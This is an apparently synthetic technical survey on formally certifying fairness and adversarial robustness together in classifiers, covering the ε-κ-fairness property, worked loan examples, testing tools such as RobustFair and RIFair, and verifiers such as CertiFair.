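# Certifying fairness and adversarial robustness together, with input tolerances and confidence thresholds

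## The property: same answer for a changed group and slightly changed features, when the classifier is confident

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. On tabular data, each input is a row of features, such as a loan applicant's income, savings, age and gender. The program learns from past rows to label new ones "approve" or "reject". A classifier that is accurate on past cases can still have two faults. It may answer differently for two applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute, which is a feature such as gender, ethnicity or age that should not decide the outcome. It may also change its answer when some other feature changes by a trivial amount. Researchers study the first fault as a problem of fairness and the second as a problem of robustness.

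Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) stated a requirement that covers both fairness and adversarial robustness in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. If the classifier's confidence about one person exceeds a threshold κ, it must give the same answer for every person of another group whose non-sensitive features each differ by no more than a tolerance ε. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) call this property ε-κ-fairness in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*. The property covers every possible input, so testing a sample can refute it, but establishing it requires a proof.

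### A loan decision and its confidence

Zhao and colleagues use a small loan classifier as their running example. Its three inputs are income (from 0 to 1,000), race (coded from 0 to 4) and age. Each of its three decision trees applies a few yes-or-no tests to the inputs and returns a number. For an applicant with income 500, race code 1 and age 48, the trees return 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72, for a total of 2.27. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), converts this total to an approval score of 0.91. The classifier approves applicants who score above one half. Its confidence is the score of the chosen class, so it approves this applicant with confidence 0.91 and would reject an applicant with an approval score of 0.2 with confidence 0.8.

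A neural network does much the same with a function called softmax. Its last layer produces one number zᵢ for each class, and softmax turns these into positive scores that sum to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

The network picks the class with the largest score, and that score is its confidence. With two classes, softmax is the sigmoid of the difference between the two outputs. This confidence may not match how often the network's answer is right.

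### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone makes to an input to alter the classifier's answer. Concern about these changes began with images. Zhao and colleagues recount that Christian Szegedy and others showed that imperceptible changes to an image could alter its classification. Small changes also arise without an adversary. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) lists sensor noise and uncleaned data among the reasons to care about them.

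Local robustness concerns one given input x. The classifier is locally robust at x if every input x′ close to x gets the same class:

for all x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x′)

The double bars stand for a distance. A common choice is the largest change in any single feature, which suits tabular data because each column then has its own allowance. A proof of local robustness protects one applicant and leaves the next one unprotected. The obvious remedy is global robustness, which makes the same demand of every pair of inputs:

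for all x, x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x′)

Hardly any classifier can be globally robust. Suppose a bank's classifier approves an applicant at income 400 and rejects the same applicant at income 300, and let ε be 5. If we lower the income from 400 to 300 in steps of 5, the answer must change at some step. The incomes just before and after that step are within the tolerance of each other but get different answers, so the classifier is not globally robust. A smaller ε only adds more steps. A classifier can therefore be globally robust only if its decision never depends on a continuous feature. It may still depend on a category such as employment status, since no sequence of small steps leads from one category to another, but a lender has little use for a model that ignores income. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) makes the same point about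 local robustness, which no model has at every point "unless the model is entirely degenerate".

The same problem remains when the rule includes the sensitive attribute. Suppose the rule compares only people of different genders whose incomes are up to 5 apart. The walk can then alternate genders, from a man at 400 to a woman at 395 to a man at 390, and so on down. Each neighbouring pair must get the same answer, so income still cannot matter.

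Attribute-flip fairness avoids the trouble by setting ε to zero. Only the sensitive attribute changes and everything else stays put:

for all x, x′ that differ only in the sensitive attribute: class(x) = class(x′)

The rule holds continuous features such as income fixed, so small changes cannot add up to a large one, and a classifier can use income freely and still pass. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, built a testing tool on this idea. The rule makes only a very narrow comparison. A man with an income of 400 and a woman with an income of 399 are not a pair, so a classifier could treat them differently without breaking the rule.

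### Exempting inputs near the boundary

Every pair of inputs that violates global robustness straddles a decision boundary, the line in the input space where the answer changes. Two papers from 2021 present ways to exempt these pairs.

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) covers detectors for spam accounts, spam links and cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly mines cryptocurrency on its visitors' computers. Attackers can change some features of their pages very easily. For example, if a detector checks whether a page uses a known hash function, an attacker can rename the function. These features still improve accuracy when nobody is trying to evade detection, so the paper's "high confidence" property is a compromise that lets the detector use them. If the detector rates an input malicious with a confidence of at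 least δ, then no change to the easily changed features, however large, may turn the verdict to benign. The cryptojacking experiments set δ to 0.98. When the detector is less confident, changes to these features may still alter the verdict. The property does not restrict changes from benign to malicious, because nobody disguises a harmless page as a malicious one.

Replacing "low-cost features" with "sensitive attribute" in Chen and colleagues' property gives attribute-flip fairness with a confidence threshold, in one direction. They also defined a property with a tolerance ε that limits how far the detector's score may move between neighbouring inputs, but this property has no threshold.

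Leino and colleagues instead let the model abstain. They add an extra class, written ⊥, which the network chooses unless the leading class is so far ahead that moving the input by ε could not erase its lead. The required lead is calculated from a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast each output can change as the input moves. Two close inputs then violate global robustness only if both get real classes and those classes differ. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always abstains passes trivially. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a paper on tree-based classifiers, points out that the definition cannot be used to judge traditional classifiers, because they have no ⊥ to output.

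A confidence threshold avoids that difficulty, because most classifiers already produce a score. Athavale and colleagues, who credit Chen's group for the inspiration, apply the threshold to ordinary neural networks and to changes from any class to any other. This works because two classes tie for first place on a decision boundary, so neither can have a softmax score above 0.5, and a neural network's confidence rises continuously from there. With two classes, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, between the two outputs. The network is robust above that threshold if the gap cannot grow from zero to more than 1.39 within a distance ε of the boundary.

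With two classes, every input off the boundary has a confidence above 0.5. Setting κ to 0.5 therefore exempts only exact ties, and the walk from one income to another refutes the property much as before.

### The two formulas

Write conf(x) for the confidence at x, and let each feature i have its own tolerance εᵢ. For a numerical feature the distance d(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) is the size of the difference. For a categorical feature Athavale and colleagues set it to 0 if the categories match and 1 if they do not, with a tolerance of 0.5, so that non-sensitive categories have to match. The first property is ε-κ-robustness:

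for all x, x′: if d(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ εᵢ for every feature i, and conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′)

If the classifier is more than κ confident about an input, it assigns the same class after any change to the input's features that the tolerances permit.

ε-κ-fairness, the joint property, lifts the tolerance from the sensitive attribute and demands a change there instead:

for all x, x′: if d(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ εᵢ for every non-sensitive feature i, and the sensitive attribute of x differs from that of x′, and conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′)

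If the classifier is more than κ confident about a person, its decision stays the same when that person's group changes and their other features shift by up to the tolerances.

In the loan example, Zhao and colleagues set κ to 0.8, treat race as the sensitive attribute and allow income and age to change by up to 5 each. An applicant with income 500, race code 1 and age 48 gets a loan with confidence 0.91, so the property applies. For an applicant with the same income, race code 2 and age 51, the trees return −0.02, 0.70 and −1.30, which sum to −0.62. The approval score falls to 0.35, and the classifier rejects the applicant. The two applicants differ only in race and by 3 in age, which is within the tolerance, so the pair is a counterexample and the classifier is not ε-κ-fair.

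The second applicant's rejection has a confidence of only 0.65, but the pair still violates the property because the formula applies the threshold only to x, whose approval is confident. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) introduced a weaker variant for robustness that counts only pairs in which both predictions are confident.

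The published versions of ε-κ-fairness differ in how they handle several sensitive attributes. Athavale and colleagues require every listed sensitive attribute to differ between x and x′, as do Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*. Zhao and colleagues require at least one to differ. The two rules are equivalent when only one attribute is listed. If gender and ethnicity are both listed, a man and a woman of the same ethnicity form a pair only under the "at least one" rule. That rule therefore gives the stronger guarantee, and a classifier could be certified under the "every" rule while treating men and women of the same ethnicity differently.

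Three separate proofs under the "every" rule, one for gender alone, one for ethnicity alone and one for both, together prove the property under the "at least one" rule, provided that each proof holds fixed any sensitive attribute it does not list. Athavale and colleagues name one attribute per query in their experiments, so their results are the same under either rule. Readers of a certificate that lists several attributes need to know which rule it uses.

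### Two runs at once

Most properties that engineers verify are safety properties, which a single bad run of the system can refute. For example, a single input with confidence below κ refutes the property "The network's confidence is always at least κ". Local robustness is also a safety property, because x is fixed in advance and one bad x′ refutes it.

ε-κ-fairness is different. A rejected applicant proves nothing alone, and neither does an approved one. Only the two together show the fault. Computer scientists call a property of this kind a 2-safety property: a pair of runs can refute it, and a single run may not. It belongs to the larger family of hyperproperties, which relate several runs of one system to each other. The idea is familiar from computer security. To show that a program does not leak a password, one compares two runs that differ only in the password and checks that an observer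 sees the same output. Put gender in place of the password and the loan decision in place of the output, and that is attribute-flip fairness.

Standard verification tools for neural networks reason about one run. The way round this is self-composition, which here means building a product network: two copies of the same network, side by side, with the same weights and no connections between them. The product network takes the pair (x, x′) as one long input and returns the pair of answers as one long output. A statement about two runs of the original is now a statement about one run of the product, and an existing tool can work on it. The tool searches for a single input to the product network that meets all of these conditions:

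- x and x′ satisfy the tolerances and differ in the sensitive attribute;
- the first copy's confidence exceeds κ;
- the two copies choose different classes.

If the solver returns "sat", the two halves of the input it found form the counterexample. If it returns "unsat", no such input exists and the property holds. Chen and colleagues used the same technique for their rule-based detectors, doubling the variables in their encoding.

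The construction is general, but it takes a lot of computation. A ReLU network, the usual kind in this field, is made of units that are each on or off for a given input. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns for a solver to check, and two copies have up to 2²ⁿ. The solver also cannot limit its search to the area around one known applicant, as it can for local robustness, because both halves of the input range over the whole space.

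### Equal treatment of individuals and equal rates for groups

ε-κ-fairness belongs to the tradition of individual fairness, which compares one person with another. Its best-known statement comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*: people who are similar with respect to the task should get similar treatment. They suppose a metric d that measures how similar two people are for the task at hand, and they require the difference between two people's chances of each outcome to be no greater than the distance d between them. John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, turned this into something to verify. For them a model is biased if there is a pair of valid inputs that are close to each other and that the model treats differently.

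In ε-κ-fairness, the tolerances serve as the similarity metric. Two people count as similar if no non-sensitive feature differs by more than its ε. This is easy to compute but rather crude, because it treats a change of 5 in income as negligible for rich and poor applicants alike. Whoever sets ε also decides which people count as similar. Dwork and colleagues wanted that decision to be public and open to argument, with the metric perhaps coming from a regulator or a civil rights organisation.

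Group fairness instead compares outcomes across groups. Its simplest form, statistical parity, requires the classifier to approve the same share of men as of women. Galhotra and colleagues use an imaginary bank to show how far this can differ from the attribute-flip test. If the bank's software approves 30% of applicants under 40 and 40% of those over 40, its group discrimination with respect to age is 10%. If it approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings, its group discrimination with respect to race is zero, even though it applies different rules to the two races. Conversely, software that looks only at income and savings passes the attribute-flip test, because changing an applicant's age doesn't change its answer, but it approves older people more often if they tend to earn and save more.

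A proof of ε-κ-fairness is not evidence of equal approval rates, and the two aims can conflict. According to *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024), the best predictor that satisfies statistical parity typically has to make adjustments that depend on the sensitive attribute. Such adjustments can give two otherwise identical people different answers, which ε-κ-fairness forbids when the confidence is high enough. The property also doesn't depend on whether answers are correct, so a classifier that rejects everyone satisfies it. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, faces a well-known charge, quoted by Galhotra and colleagues, that it falsely flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. No certificate of individual fairness could settle this charge,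 because it concerns error rates in groups.

The more awkward gap concerns proxies, features that stand in for the sensitive attribute. The simplest way to pass the attribute-flip test is to delete the gender or ethnicity column, because flipping the attribute then leaves the classifier's input unchanged. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this standard too permissive, because a zip code can carry much of the same information as ethnicity. Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding and give redlining as the classic case, in which a lender refuses whole neighbourhoods whose residents are mostly people of colour or poor, without needing to ask about race. Galhotra and colleagues report a less deliberate example from 2016, when the software for Amazon's free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods even though it did not explicitly consider race.

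A redlining classifier can be certified as ε-κ-fair. The formula changes the applicant's ethnicity but holds the zip code fixed, so it compares a black and a white applicant from the same refused neighbourhood. Both are rejected, so the pair passes. Comparing the black applicant with a white applicant from an approved neighbourhood would expose the redlining, but the formula never does this because their zip codes differ. The tolerance ε helps a little with numerical proxies. If two groups' incomes typically differ by 3 and ε is 5, the property compares typical members of each group. If they differ by 50, it does not, and raising ε to 50 would forbid the classifier to act on income differences that a lender may have good reason to use.

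### Four datasets

Four public datasets recur in this work. German Credit describes 1,000 people who asked a bank for credit and labels each a good or a bad risk. Adult, also called Census Income, holds census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The version Kresse and colleagues prepared has 46,033 people and seven features. COMPAS holds records of criminal defendants, with estimates of their risk of reoffending from the tool of the same name. Athavale and colleagues and Kresse and colleagues both sort these estimates into three classes. Law School follows roughly 27,000 American law students from 1991 to 1997, and the task is to use test scores, grades and personal details to predict who will pass the bar exam.

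## Why passing a fairness test and a robustness test does not settle the joint property

Without a confidence threshold, a classifier that passes tests for attribute-flip fairness and ε-κ-robustness also has the joint property, ε-κ-fairness, because any change that the joint property allows is a change of group followed by a small shift in the other features. With a threshold, a classifier can pass both tests and still not be ε-κ-fair. A classifier can also be ε-κ-fair without being robust.

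### The proof without a threshold

Let x be an applicant from group A with other features n. Let x′ be an applicant from group B whose other features n′ lie within the tolerances of n. Let m be an intermediate applicant from group B whose other features are exactly n. Suppose the classifier passes the fairness test and the robustness test everywhere.

1. The applicants x and m differ only in group, so attribute-flip fairness gives them the same class.
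2. The applicants m and x′ belong to the same group and their features lie within the tolerances, so robustness gives them the same class.

It follows that x and x′ get the same class, which is the joint property.

Conversely, the joint property implies both attribute-flip fairness and robustness. Attribute-flip fairness is the joint property with n′ = n. For robustness, take two applicants x and y from group A who lie within the tolerances of each other, and let m again be the group B applicant with the features of x. The joint property covers the pairs (x, m) and (m, y), because the members of each pair belong to different groups. So x and y both get the same class as m.

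Without a confidence threshold, then, the joint property is equivalent to attribute-flip fairness and robustness together. The proof assumes that m is a valid input, which is true if the input space contains every combination of feature values. But the result has little practical use, because almost no useful classifier satisfies either side of the equivalence when ε is above zero.

### Where the proof breaks

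Now suppose each rule applies only when the classifier is more than κ confident about the first applicant of the pair. If it is that confident about x, attribute-flip fairness still gives m the same class as x. But the second step needs robustness at m, which applies only if the classifier is also more than κ confident about m, and neither test guarantees that. The classifier may be confident about an applicant from group A but not about an otherwise identical applicant from group B, and a small shift in the second applicant's features can then change the predicted class.

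Changing the features first and the group second does not help. The intermediate applicant is then a member of group A with the features n′, and attribute-flip fairness covers this person only if the classifier's confidence about them is above κ. If the classifier is more than κ confident about x′, robustness at x′ guarantees that m gets the same class as x′, so there is no violation. A classifier that passes both separate tests can therefore break the joint property only where it is confident about x and has a confidence of κ or less about x′ and both intermediate applicants. A rule that counted only pairs of confident predictions would miss all these violations.

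The proof still holds in one common case, when the classifier does not receive the sensitive attribute. x and m then give the classifier the same input, so they get the same confidence. For such a classifier, ε-κ-fairness and ε-κ-robustness are the same requirement.

The threshold also breaks the reverse implication. Suppose a classifier approves everyone in group B with confidence 0.6. In group A, it approves applicants whose income is at least 400 with confidence 0.9 and rejects the rest with confidence 0.6. Let κ be 0.7 and the tolerance on income be 5. The only confident decisions are the approvals in group A. The classifier also approves everyone in group B, so it is ε-κ-fair. It is not ε-κ-robust, because it confidently approves a group A applicant at 400 and rejects another at 398. Decision trees can easily produce a jump like this because their scores change in steps, whereas a neural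 network's confidence would have to rise very steeply.

Athavale and colleagues present their definition as the first to unify global robustness and global fairness for neural networks. Both properties fit one template, with a different condition for which pairs of inputs count, so one verifier can handle both. Zhao and colleagues go a little further and treat global robustness as a form of fairness, because both require similar predictions for similar individuals. That is a reasonable way to organise the subject, but each property still needs its own proof, and a certificate for one does not certify the other.

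### An illustration with two groups

The following classifier is an illustration. Each applicant has a group, A or B, and a score t from 0 to 10. The classifier assigns a probability of approval of t/10 in group A and (t − 1)/10 in group B, but never below 0. It approves applicants whose probability exceeds one half, so they need a score above 5 in group A and above 6 in group B. The tolerance ε on the score is 1.5.

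Assume both groups are the same size and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Coverage is the share of all applicants whose confidence exceeds κ. The other columns give the share of those confident applicants who have no violating partner, following Zhao and colleagues' definitions of their fairness and robustness measures.

| κ | Coverage | Pass attribute flip | Pass robustness | Pass joint test |
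|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 100% | 87.5% | 81% |
| 0.65 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| 0.70 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At κ = 0.7, the classifier is confident about scores below 3 and above 7 in group A, and about scores below 4 and above 8 in group B. Each group has 6 confident points out of 10, for a total of 12 out of 20.

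Changing the group moves the probability by at most 0.1, which cannot bring a confident applicant across one half. A shift of 1.5 in the score moves the probability by at most 0.15, which isn't enough either. The model therefore passes the fairness test and the robustness test, taken separately, for every confident applicant.

Changing the group and the score together can move the approval probability by 0.25, which is enough to reverse a decision. Suppose the classifier approves an applicant from group A with a score of 7.2 at confidence 0.72. An applicant from group B with a score of 5.7 is within the tolerance, but the classifier rejects them because their approval probability is 0.47. The classifier approves an applicant from group B with a score of 7.2 at confidence 0.62, which is below κ, so the robustness test does not check whether lowering that applicant's score to 5.7 reverses the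 decision.

The same thing happens to everyone in group A with a score from 7 to 7.5. The reverse happens in group B from 3.5 to 4, where the classifier confidently rejects applicants but approves some members of group A whose scores are up to 1.5 higher. These two ranges make up 1 of the 12 points where the classifier is confident, so the joint measure is 11/12, or about 92%.

At κ = 0.5, the attribute-flip test fails for scores from 5 to 6 in both groups, where the classifier approves group A and rejects group B, so 90% of applicants pass. The robustness test and the joint test each pass 70%, but they fail different sets of applicants. The robustness test fails within 1.5 of each group's own cut-off, which is from 3.5 to 6.5 in group A and from 4.5 to 7.5 in group B. The joint test depends on the distance to the other group's cut-off, so it fails from 4.5 to 7.5 in group A and from 3.5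 to 6.5 in group B. Only 60% of applicants pass both the robustness test and the joint test.

Attribute-flip fairness needs a confidence threshold of at least 0.60 and robustness needs at least 0.65, but the joint property needs at least 0.75. If a bank stopped at 0.65 because both tests had passed, its results would cover 70% of applicants, but the joint property would fail for one in seven of them. At 0.75, the joint certificate covers half of all applicants.

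The three thresholds exceed one half by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and the first two add up to the third. This suggests a safe way to combine separate results when there are two classes. If changing the group never moves the approval probability by more than a, and a shift within the tolerances never moves it by more than b, then the joint property holds at κ = 0.5 + a + b. The bank needs to know a and b, which a pass or fail result does not include. The resulting threshold may be higher than necessary, because the two largest movements may occur at different inputs.

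### Searching tabular models for both failures

How often do trained classifiers fail in a way that one kind of test overlooks? Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RobustFair*, looked for such failures in tabular data. Their standard is accurate fairness. A classifier meets it for an applicant if it gives the correct answer to that applicant and to every counterpart who differs only in sensitive attributes. The answer can then fall into four categories:

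- true fair, if the applicant and all the counterparts get the correct answer;
- true biased, if the applicant gets the correct answer and a counterpart does not;
- false fair, if everyone gets the same wrong answer;
- false biased, if the applicant gets a wrong answer and a counterpart gets a different one.

A robustness test checks only whether the model's answer for an applicant stays correct, so it accepts true biased cases, in which that answer is correct but someone who differs only in a protected attribute gets a different one. A fairness test compares the two answers without checking whether they are correct, and therefore accepts false fair cases, in which the answers agree but are wrong.

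The RobustFair tool searches for all three kinds of failure. It starts from a real applicant and picks the counterpart for whom the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, changes most with the features. For each non-sensitive feature, it then calculates whether an increase would raise or lower the loss for each of the two people. It uses features that move both losses in the same direction to make both answers wrong, and features that move them in opposite directions to make the answers differ. A later phase makes smaller changes to the cases already found, one feature at a time.

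Li and colleagues ran the tool on six-layer neural networks for German Credit, Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing, a dataset on a bank's sales campaigns. They started from 100 applicants per dataset and considered all the sensitive attributes together. They compared the results with those of four standard attacks on accuracy and two fairness-testing tools.

RobustFair produced an average of about 9,100 altered applicants per dataset, of which about 7,700 were failures. A robustness test would have accepted the 52% of failures that were true biased, and a fairness test would have accepted the 23% that were false fair. Either test would have caught the remaining 25%, which were false biased.

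The other tools show a similar imbalance. Between 37% and 58% of the failures from the four accuracy attacks were true biased, so these attacks created many unfair decisions without detecting them. The two fairness tools rarely had the opposite problem. Only 1% and 7% of their failures were false fair, because they search for answers that differ and so seldom end at a pair of matching errors.

RobustFair's advantage over the other tools is that it detects both wrong and biased answers. Li and colleagues emphasise that it found several times as many failures, but part of the reason is that it generated more inputs: about 14,200 on the Adult dataset, against 5,056 for the most productive accuracy attack and 2,366 for the more productive fairness tool. RobustFair's inputs led to wrong answers less often than that attack's (52% against 60%) and to biased answers less often than that fairness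 tool's (67% against 88%).

RobustFair's split between "true" and "false" is less certain than its split between "fair" and "biased", because only the first needs a true label. Nobody knows whether an invented applicant would repay a loan, so RobustFair estimates the label. It extends the loss in a straight line from the original applicant to the altered one and solves for the label that would produce that loss. But it calculates the slope of the line as if the label stays the same, so to a first approximation the formula returns the original label. Any departure from that label comes largely from approximation error.

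RobustFair also omits the comparison that ε-κ-fairness makes. It alters an applicant and compares the result with counterparts who have exactly the same altered features, which amounts to an attribute-flip test at many new points. It would never compare the group A applicant at 7.2 with the group B applicant at 5.7.

After Li and colleagues retrained the networks with these failures, the share of test cases that met individual fairness rose from 79.3% to 89.0%, and the share that met accurate fairness rose from 73.0% to 80.2%. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.3%.

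### Letting the two members of a pair change separately

The same first author, Xuran Li, later applied the idea to text. *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines robust individual fairness for a text with a known true label. The model's error against that label must stay below a fixed bound for every version of the text that mentions a different gender, religion or other sensitive attribute, and for every rewording of those versions that keeps the meaning.

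A theorem connects this joint requirement to the separate fairness and robustness requirements. If the joint requirement holds with an error bound e, the model is robust with the same bound, and its predictions for two counterparts differ by at most 2e, since each lies within e of the same true label. Conversely, robustness and a limit on the gap between counterparts together give only a weaker guarantee, in which the two allowances add up, as in the loan illustration.

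The true label makes the problem easier when every version of a text has the same correct answer, because robust individual fairness is then robustness tested on every version. A tester who reworded both the "he" text and the "she" text and checked both answers against the label would find any failure that breaks the requirement. A robustness test misses the biased cases because it checks only one member of the pair. ε-κ-fairness does not use a true label, and its threshold can exempt the intermediate applicant, so testing both members for robustness can still miss failures of the joint property.

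The search tool, RIFair, uses only the model's outputs. It ranks the words of a text by how much the prediction changes when each one is removed, then replaces the most influential words with synonyms generated by a language model, Qwen2.5-7B. A second model keeps a synonym only if the original and the replacement each imply the other with high enough probability. RIFair may choose different synonyms for the two members of a pair, for example replacing "talk" with "discuss" in the man's text and with "chat" in the woman's.

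Allowing different substitutions in the two texts resembles the tolerance in ε-κ-fairness. To measure its effect, Li and colleagues ran the search once with the same substitutions in both texts and once with separate ones. The model kept its correct answer on only the original text in 7.9% of cases with shared substitutions and 18.0% with separate ones. It kept its correct answer on only the counterpart in 6.5% and 19.5% of cases, respectively. Errors on both texts barely changed, from 22.0% to 24.7%, since one substitution can mislead the model on both. Of the experiments described here, this one bears most directly on the joint property, because it shows that many unfair decisions come to light only when the group and the other features differ at the same time.

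The main experiments used four language models of moderate size (BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3) and four tasks: identifying professions from biographies, detecting toxic comments, judging sentiment, and predicting income from Adult records that Qwen2.5 had turned into sentences. The models resisted a standard robustness attack in 71% of cases and two fairness attacks in 97%, but resisted RIFair in only 59%. Some drop was inevitable because RIFair succeeds if it finds either kind of failure.

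The best model also depended on the test. DistilBERT ranked first for robustness but last for the joint requirement, for which DeBERTa-v3 ranked first. However, the joint scores ranged only from 0.574 to 0.605, so the change in ranking is based on small differences.

Li and colleagues used RIFair to target one kind of failure at a time and see what single scores miss. When it targeted one correct and one incorrect answer, the robustness score recorded failures in 7% of cases and the joint score in 25%, so the robustness score missed nearly three quarters of the failures. When it targeted two matching errors, the fairness score recorded failures in 6% of cases and the joint score in 31%, so the fairness score missed about four fifths. Because RIFair targeted the failures that each single score misses, these figures show how large the gap can become under attack, but they are poor estimates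 of how common such failures are in ordinary use.

The results also depend on what counts as a small change. Li and colleagues repeated the search on Adult with a looser rule that accepted any word close to the original in a numerical map of word meanings. Resistance fell from 69% to 51%, but many of the new "failures" came from substitutions such as "Guangzhou" for "China", which change the facts and possibly the correct answer. Setting ε too large in ε-κ-fairness likewise allows changes that may alter the correct answer.

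RobustFair and RIFair require correct answers, which ε-κ-fairness does not. They also use no confidence threshold, so they count failures that ε-κ-fairness exempts. Both tools only search for failures, so they cannot certify a model.

### Do fairness and robustness conflict?

Researchers studying group fairness have reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether training a classifier to be fairer makes it more or less robust. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that the two aims pull the decision boundary in opposite directions. They define fairness as accuracy parity, which means that the classifier has the same error rate in every group.

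The main argument uses a single feature and two classes. The feature follows a bell curve in each class, but the curve of the positive class is K times as wide. For simplicity, the class is also the protected group. The classifier places a cut-off between the two averages. The most accurate cut-off makes almost no errors in the narrow class and most of its errors in the wide one. To equalise the error rates, training must move the cut-off towards the narrow class, where cases are densely packed. More cases then lie close to the boundary, so a small perturbation can push more of them across. Training for robustness moves the cut-off the other way, out of the dense region.

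With averages of −1 and 1 and K = 5, their formulas give a most accurate cut-off of about 0.79, which misclassifies 4% of the narrow class and 48% of the wide one. The fair cut-off is about −0.67 and misclassifies 37% of each. Equalizing the error rates here greatly reduces accuracy as well as robustness, which suggests that the example is rather extreme.

*On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, peer-reviewed version) reports the same tendency in image classifiers, where fair models had boundary errors up to 9% larger than ordinary ones. A boundary error is a correct answer that a small perturbation overturns. The paper proposes a training loss with an upper limit as a partial remedy. Under the usual losses, a few badly misclassified cases can shift the decision boundary a long way, and the limit reduces their influence.

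*To be Robust and to be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying attacks meant to make a model unfair. Such an attack slightly alters each input to raise scores in the advantaged group and lower them in the disadvantaged one, which widens the gap between the groups' average scores. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, a gender classifier's true positive rates for young and old people differed by 0.03. A small perturbation raised the gap to 0.86.

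An attack on fairness lowers scores in the disadvantaged group and raises them in the advantaged group, while an attack on accuracy lowers the scores of people who deserve a positive answer and raises the scores of those who do not. Both attacks therefore lower the scores of deserving people in the disadvantaged group and raise the scores of undeserving people in the advantaged group. Training against either attack protects these people from the other. The two attacks move everyone else's scores in opposite directions.

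Chai and Wang cover these remaining cases by relating one person's protection to that of a similar person in the other group. For example, they bound how far an accuracy attack can move the score of a deserving member of the advantaged group. The bound is the amount by which a fairness attack can move the score of a deserving member of the disadvantaged group, plus a term that grows with the distance between the two people. The derivation treats each step of the attack as a straight line, and the extra term also grows with the number of features and steps. The bound is therefore loose when no similar person exists, and more of the paper's evidence comes from its experiments.

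The experiments cover Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and CelebA. Three standard methods for making a model fairer gave almost no protection under attack. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from examples perturbed to fool it, kept the groups closer together even though it targeted only accuracy. Combining adversarial training with a fairness method worked best. A model that Chai and Wang trained against fairness attacks also resisted accuracy attacks better. *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025), a later conference paper, also concludes that fairness robustness and accuracy robustness strengthen each other.

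These results are compatible with those of Tran and colleagues, who made models fairer on ordinary inputs and found that they became easier to attack. Chai and Wang instead made models harder to attack and found that fairness on attacked inputs improved. They also found that ordinary fairness methods fail under attack, which agrees with Tran's finding.

A third group of results concerns how evenly robustness is distributed across classes. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, argue that adversarial training easily widens differences in robustness between classes. Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, try to reduce large differences of this kind by giving hard examples more attention. A model can become more robust on average while some classes fall behind, so an average improvement does not establish whether the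 model treats classes fairly.

None of these papers measured ε-κ-fairness, and their results apply to it only partly. The classifiers of Tran and colleagues never receive the protected attribute, so for them ε-κ-fairness and ε-κ-robustness are the same property. Equalising error rates can therefore undermine the joint property by bringing people closer to the decision boundary, and it may also leave fewer people above the confidence threshold. Tran and colleagues estimate distance to the boundary by the gap between the two highest softmax scores, and found that it shrank sharply as they enforced more fairness. With two classes, a smaller gap means lower confidence.

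## Verifiers without a confidence threshold: CertiFair, Fairify, FairQuant, FairProof and FairNNV

A verifier without a confidence threshold has to check every pair of inputs, including pairs that straddle the decision boundary. Researchers built several such tools before Athavale and colleagues introduced the confidence threshold κ in 2024, and have built more since. The first tools gave a yes-or-no verdict, and almost every ordinary network fails that test. Later tools therefore report how much of the input space, or how many people, a proof covers. Other methods change the network until a proof succeeds.

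### Two copies and a tolerance for every feature

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) presents what it describes as the first sound and complete verifier for global individual fairness in neural networks. The user sets a tolerance for each feature, and these tolerances determine which property is verified. If the sensitive attribute may change freely and every other tolerance is zero, the property is attribute-flip fairness. If the numerical features also have a positive tolerance, it is the joint property without the confidence threshold κ.

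CertiFair checks the rule on a product network with an extra output, the absolute difference between the two copies' answers. This output is 0 when they agree and 1 when they disagree. Because |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0), two ReLU units can compute it, and the whole construction is still an ordinary ReLU network. A counterexample is any input that makes this output positive.

An existing verifier, PeregriNN, does the searching. The difficulty lies in ReLU units whose input a may be negative or positive, because such a unit outputs 0 in the first case and a in the second. If a lies between l and u, PeregriNN replaces the exact output y with three linear conditions:

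y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

These conditions allow every output the unit can produce and some that it cannot. If this looser problem has no solution, no counterexample exists. Any solution found may be an artefact of the approximation, so PeregriNN tightens the conditions and tries again.

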